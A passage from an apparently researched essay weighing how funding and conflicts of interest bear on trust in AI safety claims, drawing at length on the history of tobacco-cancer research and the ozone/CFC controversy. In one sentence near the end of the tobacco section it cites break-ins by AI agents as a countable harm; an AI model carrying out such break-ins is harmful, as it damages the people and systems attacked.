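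Testing the charge properly would require sorting grants by the kind of harm they address and comparing them with the applications the funder rejected. Funders do not usually publish rejections, but an inquiry with the power to see them could learn whether researchers on discrimination, labour or surveillance applied and failed, or never applied because they assumed they would fail.

### Who pays the critics?

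AI companies and investors also pay people to say that the danger is small. The political action committee Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says the committee aimed to discourage AI regulation. Gage puts the contribution from Brockman and his wife at $25 million. One of the most senior people in the industry would not spend that much to calm voters if AI companies all profited from alarm.

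In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston investigated the attacks on AI safety advocates that followed Coxon's resignation. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine surged immediately after the resignation. He found that much of the material came from an overlapping network of accounts with links to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. He concluded that the critics' accusation of a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

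Johnston's method has a weakness. He searched for accounts that were attacking AI safety and looked into their connections, but didn't do the same for accounts that were defending it. A sudden surge isn't evidence of coordination either, since many people would have reacted to the same news without it. Johnston runs an AI watchdog group, The Midas Project, and later signed the MisAnthropic Statement. He concedes that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too, and that some of the busiest critics have no known industry ties, including a few on the left who see fears about AI as industry hype.

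Both sides have political money behind them. According to Gage, political committees that favour AI safety or populist limits on the industry had spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November, while those aligned with the technology right had spent $27.9 million. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. Anyone who discounts the critics because of their backers has to discount the safety campaigners on the same grounds.

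Several people behind the MisAnthropic Statement also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business is distributing openly available models. Both could benefit if customers lost faith in Anthropic. The organisers were also not fully open about their role. On the day of publication, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said the center had "joined" a coalition, but six days later the center's newsletter said the center had led the statement.

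These interests matter less here than they would in a forecast of extinction, because outsiders can check much of what the statement alleges. Anyone can compare Anthropic's safety policy before and after February and see whether the commitment to pause was removed. If it was, the point is equally valid whether a rival's co-founder or a neutral professor makes it.

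## Tobacco research: who was believed and why

In the 1950s, some scientists reported that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Others, including some who took money from cigarette companies, answered that nobody had proved it. Most Americans took more than a decade to believe the first group. Critics of AI companies often bring up this history. In *Smokescreen*, for example, Hiscott (2025) compares the companies' hold over AI safety research with the tobacco industry's interference in medicine. The details matter for that comparison because some of the people who turned out to be right also had ties to the tobacco industry.

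### Who paid for the early evidence

In 1900, the average American adult smoked 54 cigarettes a year, and lung cancer was a rare cause of death. By 1950, the average was 3,522 cigarettes, according to *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024), a history of the US government's 1964 report on smoking written by people who worked on the report. By then, lung cancer killed more American men than prostate, colon or stomach cancer. Doctors suspected cigarettes, but they also considered car exhaust, asphalt and better diagnosis as possible explanations for the rise.

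The historian Allan Brandt described the first convincing studies in written testimony for the US government's lawsuit against Philip Morris. In St. Louis, the medical student Ernst Wynder and the surgeon Evarts Graham collected the smoking histories of 684 lung cancer patients and compared them with those of similar people without the disease. Graham smoked heavily and had doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, partly because he expected smoke to damage both lungs equally. A finding that goes against a researcher's habits and earlier opinion deserves some extra weight, for the same reason as a warning given against the speaker's own interests.

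Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began a similar study in London in 1948 for the government-funded Medical Research Council. When the first results pointed to cigarettes, they waited for more data before announcing them. They later followed 40,000 British doctors, recording who smoked and then who died. This avoided a weakness of the hospital studies, where patients who already had cancer may have remembered their smoking differently.

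In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society, a charity, followed 188,000 men in nine states for 44 months. Smokers died of lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers. Harold Dorn of the US Public Health Service found the same tenfold difference among 248,000 veterans.

None of these funders sold cigarettes or anything that competed with them. The charity did have an interest in public concern about cancer, but it could have raised money just as well if the cause had been something other than smoking, such as asphalt. The British government, which paid for Doll and Hill's research, arguably had an interest in finding that smoking was not the cause. Berridge, in *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*, names the financial importance of tobacco as one influence on Britain's initial response to the evidence.

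### How the industry borrowed the look of independence

The heads of the major American tobacco companies met in December 1953 to agree on a response, with help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that the firm's founder, John Hill, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In January 1954 the companies published an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to cooperate with public health officials and to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research.

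The committee looked independent because its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a leading academic researcher and a board of outside scientists advised on which projects to fund. But the companies chose the board, and they chose nobody known to think that smoking caused disease. Two members received grants from the committee in every year they served. The committee's offices were one floor below Hill & Knowlton's in the Empire State Building, and one of the firm's employees was the committee's executive director, according to a newspaper account quoted in the notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*.

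This arrangement could protect the industry without producing any false results. Little testified in 1960 that the committee had paid for no studies of tobacco smoke, on the grounds that nobody had proved it carcinogenic. In a 1989 survey of the council's grantees, only one in six said that their research had anything to do with smoking and health. Despite taking the industry's money, the great majority believed that smoking caused a range of serious diseases. Funding them let the companies tell the public that respected scientists were still looking for the truth, when most of those scientists were working on something else.

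The industry also paid for research that bypassed the advisory board. Company lawyers picked the council's "special projects", which produced studies and witnesses useful in court and in Congress. By the 1970s the industry was covertly funding social scientists and others to stir up controversy about the benefits of smoking and cast doubt on its costs, according to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*. Barnes and Bero later found that industry ties predicted what reviews concluded about passive smoking. The industry-tied reviews were one product of this longer effort.

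Some of the largest grants went to science with no obvious connection to cigarettes. Philip Morris promised $225 million over 15 years to the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner's new institute in California, as Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported. Critics said that such grants helped the industry sow doubt about the hazards of smoking, and a few universities barred their researchers from taking them.

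Tobacco company scientists knew more about the dangers of smoking than their employers admitted. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman wrote in 1962 that the company had left many of its findings on smoke unpublished because they concerned cancer-causing compounds or material it might patent. The next year, Reynolds assured a schoolteacher that medical research had found no direct causal link between smoking and any human disease.

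### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's reply

The most formidable sceptic was Ronald Fisher, who had invented much of modern statistics and was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers. *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) is a pamphlet of his letters and lectures on the subject. Its note on the author lists his medals and fellowships and calls his assessment "fair-minded", but does not mention the consultancy.

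Fisher pointed out that smoking and cancer could be correlated even if smoking did not cause cancer. The early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke. Or a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, in which case giving up cigarettes would not protect them from it.

Fisher had some evidence for part of the second idea. If genes affect smoking, identical twins should resemble each other in their habits more than fraternal twins do. Among 51 pairs of identical male twins in Germany, 24 per cent had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with about half of 31 fraternal pairs. A critic suggested that identical twins simply copy each other. Fisher replied with British data, mostly on women, that included 27 identical pairs separated at or shortly after birth. Four of those pairs differed, compared with five of the 26 pairs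 who had grown up together. He also pointed to an oddity in the early hospital data: lung cancer patients were less likely than other patients to say that they inhaled. He wrote that anyone who blamed cigarettes should also believe that inhaling the smoke protects the lungs.

In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues published a reply that worked out how powerful Fisher's gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *R*. If a fraction *p*<sub>1</sub> of smokers and a smaller fraction *p*<sub>0</sub> of non-smokers carry it, smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

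(1 + *p*<sub>1</sub>(*R* − 1)) / (1 + *p*<sub>0</sub>(*R* − 1)).

This ratio stays below *p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub>, however large *R* becomes. If smoking itself does not raise the risk, the gene must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain a ninefold risk. It must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine. The table gives invented examples.

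| Smokers with the gene | Non-smokers with the gene | Gene multiplies risk by | Smokers' apparent extra risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 10 | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 10% | 100 | 4.6 times |
| 90% | 10% | 100 | 8.3 times |
| 90% | 5% | 20 | 9.3 times |

Heavy smokers had at least 20 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For a gene to explain that difference, no more than 5 per cent of non-smokers could carry it, even if every heavy smoker did. Fisher's twin data showed that genes have some influence on smoking, but he had not found a gene that influenced both smoking and lung cancer, let alone one this strong. The same test applies to anything else that might explain the link, such as poor diet or stress.

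Cornfield's argument made the gene implausible without ruling it out. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the gene theory's rejection mainly to the speed at which lung cancer had spread, since a population's genes do not change much in a few decades. Fisher conceded that his theory could not explain the rise, but said that smoking could not either, because lung cancer had increased faster in men while smoking had increased faster in women. But lung cancer develops long after people start smoking, and women took up cigarettes about 30 years after men, so their cancers should have come later. In 1996, researchers finally carried out the most direct test, comparing identical twins of whom only one smoked, and found more lung cancer in the smokers.

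A few scientists disputed the evidence against smoking for a long time. Burch was still contesting the evidence from time trends in a letter, *The Biology of Cancer* (1977), arguing that recorded death rates had risen at nearly the same time in both sexes. In *When Genius Errs*, Stolley (1991) judged Fisher's analysis of smoking flawed, despite his contributions to statistics.

Fisher's consultancy gave readers who could not follow the statistics good reason to discount his reputation, but scientists who could follow them still had to answer his argument. The epidemiologist David Michaels, who ran the US workplace safety agency under President Obama, accepts in *Science for Sale* (2020) that studies by hired experts are not always wrong, but he would discard any literature review by scientists in the business of giving sponsors the conclusions they need. That is reasonable for a review, because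 readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement about which studies deserve weight. Fisher's common-cause argument was different, because its strength did not depend on who made it and other statisticians could examine it without trusting him.

The same reasoning applies to the reply. Hammond and Wynder, who co-wrote it, had their own findings to defend, but anyone who distrusts them can check the inequality with school algebra.

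### Choosing the Surgeon General's committee

By 1959 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, had called smoking the main cause of the rise in lung cancer, and the American Medical Association and the tobacco industry had both challenged him. In 1961 four private health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. His administration put them off until May 1962, when a reporter asked Kennedy about smoking at a press conference. He replied that the matter was sensitive and the stock market was in enough trouble already. Two weeks later, Burney's successor, Luther Terry, announced an expert committee.

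Terry let representatives of the health organisations, the American Medical Association, federal agencies and the tobacco industry help draw up the list of candidates. They met in July and produced 155 names. Anyone who had taken a strong public position on smoking was ineligible, and each representative could strike out a name for any reason. LeMaistre and colleagues recount that only five names were removed, none at the industry's request. Peter Hamill, a doctor in the Public Health Service, then chose ten members from the rest, subject to approval by Terry and Kennedy. He wanted at least one person proposed by the industry's research body, and he picked two. According to PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans to the deadly dangers*, five of the ten smoked.

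The right to object made it hard for the tobacco companies to call the committee biased, and they later praised Terry's fairness. But some people on the other side trusted him less because of it. A Minnesota couple wrote to ask how a committee drawn partly from the industry's nominees could be unbiased. David Rutstein, a professor of preventive medicine at Harvard, called the process a "popularity contest" and complained that the rule against people who had taken a stand would exclude the best scientists, since almost everyone who had worked on the problem had taken one.

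The rule soon disqualified one of Terry's own appointees, Herman Kraybill, a government scientist who was to be the committee's executive director. Kraybill told a local reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests that tobacco is a health hazard", and he had to step down before the first meeting. Terry never filled the post, and Hamill took on the extra work. About nine months later Hamill went on medical leave, exhausted and in severe pain from ruptured discs in his neck.

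The committee's task was to establish the facts, and Terry left recommendations for a second phase. With the help of more than 150 consultants, the members reviewed over 7,000 articles between November 1962 and January 1964, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The tobacco industry had helped pay for a summary of the older literature, and the members had hoped to save time by relying on it. Most of the consultants who checked the summary considered its conclusions biased, so the committee used it only as an index and went back to the original studies. When officials tried to shorten the timetable in May 1963, the members threatened to resign together at a press conference.

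To decide whether a correlation showed cause and effect, the committee asked whether different studies agreed, how large the effect was, whether it was specific to certain diseases, whether exposure came before illness, and whether the explanation fit everything else known about the disease. It concluded that cigarette smoking was "causally related to lung cancer in men" and that its effect far outweighed all other factors. Earlier reviews had reached much the same conclusion. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) argues that this one became a landmark because the committee explained its methods so fully and its members were chosen so carefully.

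One committee member, Maurice Seevers, had a financial tie to the industry, which Terry's office knew about and considered irrelevant to his appointment. Seevers, a pharmacologist at the University of Michigan, had received research money from the American Tobacco Company and was its consultant when Terry invited him. Mars and Ling (2008) found that he declared the consultancy and gave it up while he served, but a company memorandum recorded that he wanted to resume it afterwards. He led the committee's work on addiction, and its report called smoking a "habituation" rather than an addiction.

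Charles LeMaistre, another member, recalled that the others thought smoking was addictive but agreed with Seevers that they could not depart from the World Health Organization's definitions. Yet Seevers had written in 1962 that scientists should abandon those definitions. Mars and Ling consider the evidence of industry influence suggestive but not conclusive. The American Cancer Society had nominated Seevers, and many doctors at the time reserved the word "addiction" for drugs that intoxicate. A later Surgeon General reversed the finding in 1988. In the 1990s, tobacco companies' expert witnesses still relied on the 1964 definition when sick smokers sued, until Philip Morris publicly accepted that nicotine was addictive.

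The selection process excluded Kraybill for saying in public what the committee would conclude 16 months later, but it admitted Seevers, who had a financial tie. Seevers could do little to change the finding on lung cancer, because several other members were competent to judge it. None of them knew as much about addiction as he did, and the committee accepted his opinion on it.

### What changed, and how slowly

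Ten years of studies had barely changed public opinion before Surgeon General Luther Terry released his advisory committee's report in 1964. In polls with slightly different wording, 41 per cent of Americans believed that smoking caused lung cancer in 1954, 44 per cent in 1958, 38 per cent in 1962 and 78 per cent in 1968. The polls don't show how much of the rise after the report was due to the committee's credibility and how much to other influences. Terry released the report on a Saturday partly to get it into the Sunday papers, and in 1965 Congress required a health warning on every cigarette packet.

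Behaviour changed much more slowly. Cigarette consumption fell by 15 per cent in the first three months, but by only 5 per cent over the whole of 1964. It fell from 4,345 cigarettes per adult in 1963 to 759 in 2022. Between 20 and 25 million Americans have died from smoking since the report came out.

Industry money continued to delay action long after the science was settled. According to the physician Alan Blum, quoted by the Cancer History Project, the American Medical Association said almost nothing about smoking from 1964 to 1979, and in that time it took $18 million from the tobacco industry for more research. The Council for Tobacco Research lasted until 1998, when a legal settlement forced the companies to dissolve it. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that a court later barred them from rebuilding it in another form.

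### A critic who took the industry's money

Wynder, who had helped start the case against cigarettes, worked at a New York cancer hospital that received substantial support from Philip Morris. He faced threats to suppress his research until a Nobel laureate on the hospital's board intervened. In 1969 he left to found the American Health Foundation, which grew to about 200 researchers, according to the CDC.

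Philip Morris also tried to influence Wynder between 1955 and 1995 with grants and loans of equipment, and he accepted its help without revealing where it came from, according to SourceWatch's *Ernst L. Wynder*, a wiki entry that draws on a study of the company's documents. He could be useful to the company without changing his mind about lung cancer, because he wanted to develop less harmful cigarettes and Philip Morris wanted to look like a responsible company that was doing the same. Milder cigarettes turned out to offer smokers little or no protection, because people inhaled them more deeply.

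The timing and subject of the payments matter more than the fact that Wynder took them. They began after his study with Graham, which Doll and Hill's independent results supported, so they are no reason to doubt that smoking causes cancer, but they are a reason to doubt his advice about safer cigarettes. Because he had not disclosed the payments, his readers could not take them into account.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

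Tobacco companies paid for doubt about a danger, whereas many of the people who warn about AI work for AI companies or are indirectly funded by their shareholders. Hiscott acknowledges this limit to the comparison. The tobacco record therefore does not support the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger. Someone in 1960 who ignored every scientist with industry money would have become more worried about smoking, and rightly so. Applying the same rule to AI today would exclude many of the people who are most worried, along with the lobbyists whom AI investors pay to oppose regulation.

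The tobacco comparison fits much better when a company vouches for its own product. An AI developer that reports its latest model to be safe has the same interest R. J. Reynolds had, and it holds test results that outsiders cannot see. One difference is that Teague and Rodgman kept their worries inside the company, while more than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a public call for ways to slow AI development.

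Calls for more research deserve scrutiny in both tobacco and AI. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later admitted that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". AI safety researchers also call for more research, and their field benefits from it. But unlike the tobacco companies, which wanted governments to wait for the results, many of these researchers want governments to act before the results arrive.

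The history of the industry's research committee also suggests what to check when a body claims to be independent, including one that a philanthropy funds: who appointed its board, whether any board members disagree with the sponsor, and how many of its grants relate to the question the public wants answered. The committee's letterhead and its scientists' reputations were excellent, but they were not useful for judging its independence.

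Cornfield could refute Fisher, a conflicted expert, with a few lines of algebra because Hammond, Doll and others had already counted the dead and measured a ninefold risk. Researchers can also count some harms from AI, such as break-ins by AI agents, and can therefore test a conflicted expert's claims about them. There are no such counts for human extinction, so the public has to rely much more on forecasters' judgement, and forecasters' ties matter more than Fisher's did.

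## Ozone chemistry: how contested scientists became trusted

The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, paid for research that directly examined whether their product did harm, unlike tobacco companies, which paid for research that mostly avoided the question of whether theirs caused cancer. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would thin the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. The industry fought them for more than a decade. In 1988 the largest manufacturer agreed to stop making the gases, and in 1995 the two chemists shared a Nobel Prize.

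### The 1974 argument

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California at Irvine, wanted to know where CFCs go. Measurements showed that the atmosphere held roughly as much of the two main CFCs as factories had made, so almost nothing was removing them. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. They hardly react with other gases, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere passes through them.

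The molecules therefore survive long enough to drift upwards. At altitudes of 20 to 40 kilometres they meet short-wave ultraviolet light that the air above has not filtered out, and this light splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O<sub>3</sub>) and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). A loose oxygen atom then frees the chlorine, which can react with another ozone molecule. The cycle pauses when the chlorine takes hydrogen from methane instead, but a further reaction can release the chlorine. According to teaching notes from Columbia University, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules.

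Molina and Rowland calculated that an average CFC molecule would last 40 to 150 years. If emissions stayed constant, the gases would build up until yearly losses equalled yearly emissions. The atmosphere would then hold 40 to 150 years' worth of production, compared with about five years' worth in 1974, so concentrations would rise to roughly 10 to 30 times their 1974 level. Because the gases take so long to rise and break down, any damage scientists detected would keep getting worse for some time after emissions fell. Waiting for proof was therefore risky, and many AI safety researchers give a similar reason for acting early.

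The US Atomic Energy Commission, which neither made CFCs nor sold a substitute, paid for the work. Rowland recalled in *Atmospheric Chemistry* that the Commission had sponsored his research on radioactive chemistry since 1956.

### Attacks and grants from the same industry

Molina and Rowland held a press conference with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and called for a ban on CFC sprays. They warned that losing 10 per cent of the ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Their advocacy would have disqualified them both under the rule Luther Terry used to choose his smoking committee.

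*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes a hostile response that included full-page newspaper advertisements, personal attacks and efforts to blacklist academics who used science to argue for a policy. A trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, reportedly suggested that the two chemists worked for the KGB. Andersen and his co-authors helped carry out the treaty that eventually restricted CFCs, so their account comes from the winning side.

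DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC production capacity, was more careful. It asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science, and a spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company also promised to stop production if "credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". DuPont would judge what was credible, but the promise was public and critics could quote it back. Customers did not wait for better science. Johnson Wax, a consumer products company, announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, and others followed. In 1978 the US government banned most remaining uses in aerosols.

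Meanwhile the manufacturers were paying for atmospheric research through a panel they had set up under the Chemical Manufacturers Association in 1972, two years before the ozone warning. By June 1985 the panel had considered about 580 proposals and committed $16.9 million to projects, according to *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985). Unlike the tobacco industry's research council, it funded work on the disputed question: how fast chlorine reacts, how much of it is in the stratosphere, and whether ozone is declining. Its grantees included James Lovelock, the British scientist whose measurements had prompted Molina and Rowland's work.

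Some grants paid for research into possibilities that would have suited the companies. Modellers calculated that CFCs might last only 10 to 20 years, and so do less damage to ozone, if something near the ground destroyed them, such as sunlight acting on gas stuck to desert sand. Through the panel, the industry also helped to pay for a five-year programme to measure how long CFCs last. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Recent Research Results and Ongoing and Planned Research Programmes* (1986) reported lifetimes of 75 years for one of the main CFCs and 110 for the other, which ruled out the shorter estimate and fell within Molina and Rowland's range.

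The panel's conclusions were more slanted than its data. In that 1986 paper, it told a United Nations committee that two university teams had found no significant trend in total ozone, and that a model predicted a loss of only 0.4 per cent by 2000. The same paper reported that ozone between 38 and 43 kilometres up had fallen by 0.32 per cent a year from 1970 to 1981, with a margin of error of 0.17. Models predicted that chlorine would have its largest percentage effect in this layer. Someone who read only the overall forecast would have felt reassured and missed this evidence for the theory. A year earlier, the panel had also asserted that there was time for more experiments "without significant risk" to public health, though no experiment had shown this.

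### Why the forecasts kept changing

The scientists' changing predictions made it harder for outsiders to trust them. Maxwell and Briscoe report that around 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 per cent, but that its 1982 and 1983 reports suggested only 2 to 4 per cent.

The forecasts changed because laboratories had remeasured how fast certain molecules react and modellers had used the new rates, not because of any change in the ozone layer. N. D. Sze, a modeller with industry funding, lowered his forecast of ozone loss from 6 per cent to 3.2 per cent when he adopted the rates that NASA recommended in 1982. The case for regulation weakened, and the Reagan administration already had little interest in it. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

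A lay person who judged the Academy by its track record might have understandably but wrongly concluded that it had exaggerated the danger. Experts should lower their estimates when the data change, and this revision hurt the cause of those who wanted a ban. The lower figure also turned out to be a poor guide, because the models left out reactions on solid surfaces.

Molina and Rowland admitted in 1974 that almost nothing was known about reactions on surfaces. In 1984 the industry panel paid for a study of how chlorine nitrate, a fairly inert compound, reacts with water vapour and hydrogen chloride. Earlier work suggested that surfaces greatly speed up both reactions, so the researchers planned to use large chambers to limit the effect of the walls. This was a sensible way to measure reactions in open air, but over Antarctica the surface reactions were the ones that mattered. Government-funded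 modellers had also left them out, so the forecast would still have been wrong if every researcher had been independent of industry.

### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above its station at Halley Bay had fallen by about half in a decade. Joseph Farman, who led the work, confidently blamed CFCs. Andersen and colleagues, who side with him, concede that he went beyond the evidence. Solomon explains in *The National Ozone Expedition, 1986* that other scientists thought changing air movements or the solar cycle might be responsible.

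These theories made different predictions. If chlorine was destroying the ozone, the lower stratosphere over Antarctica should contain far more chlorine monoxide than normal. Eighteen scientists went to McMurdo Station between August and November 1986 to check. A team from the State University of New York at Stony Brook measured chlorine monoxide from its faint radio emissions and found 50 to 100 times as much as standard models predicted. A government team used visible light to measure a related molecule, chlorine dioxide, and found about 50 times the predicted amount. The industry panel had been funding the Stony Brook group's efforts to detect chlorine monoxide from the ground since 1976.

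Many sceptics were still not persuaded, so in 1987 NASA flew instruments into the ozone hole. The Chemical Manufacturers Association also took part, according to the trade magazine C&EN. On 23 August, chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the aircraft flew south, but ozone stayed level. Data published by NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, show that by 16 September, after the sun had returned, ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high. Importantly, the chlorine was there first, and the ozone disappeared once sunlight could set off the reactions.

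Zurer (1988), in *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctica*, reported that scientists who had insisted on natural causes for ozone loss a year earlier had conceded. She added that, in retrospect, the 1986 data had already been sufficient.

The chemistry of the ozone hole differed from the version Molina and Rowland had published in 1974. They had been right about the cause, but no one had predicted where the damage would be worst. Clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter provide surfaces on which inert chlorine compounds become active. When the sun returns, pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules drive a cycle that accounts for about 80 per cent of the ozone loss. Molina and other colleagues worked out that cycle after the hole appeared.

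### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont's reversal

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty restricting CFCs, on 16 September 1987, the same day as the decisive flight and before anyone had analysed the strongest evidence. The treaty called for freezing CFC consumption at its 1986 level and then halving it by 1998.

DuPont changed its position in September 1986, when it came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. In June, two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, had run models with assumptions similar to those in an international assessment led by Robert Watson of NASA. They found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. The company did not have to take the assessment's calculations on trust, because its own staff could repeat them.

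DuPont supported limits on CFCs before it was willing to stop making them. In a letter of 4 March 1988, reprinted in the Greenpeace case study *Du Pont*, the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 24 March the company announced that it would phase out production entirely.

Between those dates, the Ozone Trends Panel published its findings. Watson had assembled more than 100 scientists to check an alarming satellite record, which showed global ozone falling by about 1 per cent a year. They found that the satellite's instrument had degraded in space, and corrected its readings against ground stations. The corrected loss was about 2.5 per cent over the previous decade, steepest in winter at high latitudes. Wayne Evans, a Canadian government scientist, objected strongly to the way the panel had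 revised some of the ground measurements. But the panel had cut the satellite estimate of ozone loss by roughly three-quarters, which made it harder to accuse the panel of exaggeration.

McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, and he and Steed recommended the phase-out to their managers as soon as the report appeared. He was one of more than 100 scientists, many of whom could have caught him if he had distorted a result. The Surgeon General's committee, by contrast, deferred on addiction to Maurice Seevers, a tobacco consultant. McFarland's membership also meant that someone DuPont trusted had watched the panel reach its conclusions.

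### Engineers on the treaty's panels

The treaty requires reviews of its controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, according to the United Nations' *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, had already set up four panels in 1988, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Andersen and colleagues say the panels accepted only qualified experts and published their findings without political censorship. Such praise often comes from insiders. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, describe their contributors as "intimately involved" in the work.

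Tolba let engineers from industry and the armed forces sit on the technology panel. He had little choice, since most of the people who knew how to clean circuit boards without CFCs worked for companies that cleaned them. These engineers might have called a change impossible because their employers found it expensive. Tolba reduced that risk by looking mainly to organisations that had already promised to give up CFCs, so their engineers' interest lay in finding alternatives that worked.

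It also helped to hear from companies that used CFCs as well as those that made them. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less harm to ozone, and warned Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon do the job. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning anyway, or found that they could skip the cleaning. By 2017 about 85 per cent of former uses had ended or switched to alternatives without fluorinated chemicals. A panel drawn only from chemical manufacturers would probably have overestimated the need for HCFCs.

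The original treaty was too weak. Peter Usher of the UN Environment Programme told scientists in May 1988 that the Antarctic hole was forming with about 3 parts per billion of chlorine in the atmosphere, and that the agreed cuts would let chlorine rise to 6 or 7. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. According to a White House document from the Clinton years, the expert assessments played a key role in these tougher rules. Global production of ozone-depleting chemicals has since fallen by 99 per cent.

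### Who deserves the credit

Peter Haas, whose definition of an epistemic community appeared earlier, used ozone as one of his main cases. In his 1992 article *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, he argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and influenced both the timing and the strictness of the rules. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Rowland, Molina and Watson among Haas's members, but also Richard Benedick, who negotiated the treaty for the United States. The network's influence on the rules is less surprising if its members include people who negotiated them.

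Edward Parson puts more weight on institutions. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* he credits the formal assessments, which gave governments an agreed statement of the science, and the technology panels, which kept finding that further cuts were feasible. The Belfer Center's *One Expert's Opinion* (2003), a notice for the book, presented the ozone success as a model for solving other large environmental problems. Parson's explanation fits the years after 1987 best, because the technology panels did not exist when governments signed the treaty that year.

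Others emphasize the role of the chemical companies. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that people often cite the treaty as one of the clearest cases of business influence on environmental diplomacy, and writes that firms such as DuPont helped shape governments' negotiating positions. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. One of its managers testified that nobody mentioned money in the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had already settled on substitutes in 1986.

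The commercial explanation accounts convincingly for DuPont's preference for a worldwide ban over a purely American one, but it is weaker on why any ban was likely. DuPont had shelved its work on substitutes when the threat of regulation faded, and resumed it only after the Antarctic discovery revived the threat. It also had no finished substitute to sell. Company officials said in 1988 that alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

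Some sceptics even claimed that the manufacturers had invented the ozone scare to sell substitutes. This closely resembles the charge that AI companies spread fear to win favourable rules. DuPont did hope to profit from regulation, and it became keener on the science once it had something to gain. But the warning came 12 years before DuPont supported limits, from chemists whom the industry attacked, so the company's hope of profit was not evidence that the danger was invented.

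Molina and Rowland were no more independent in 1988 than in 1974, so independence cannot explain why people came to treat them differently. Better measurements explain much more of the change. Independence was most valuable at the start, when a funder with nothing to sell paid the two chemists to follow a question wherever it led. The industry's own programme, then two years old, had not raised the alarm. Later, industry money did little damage to the measurements because government scientists were measuring the same things with other instruments.

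### What carries over to AI

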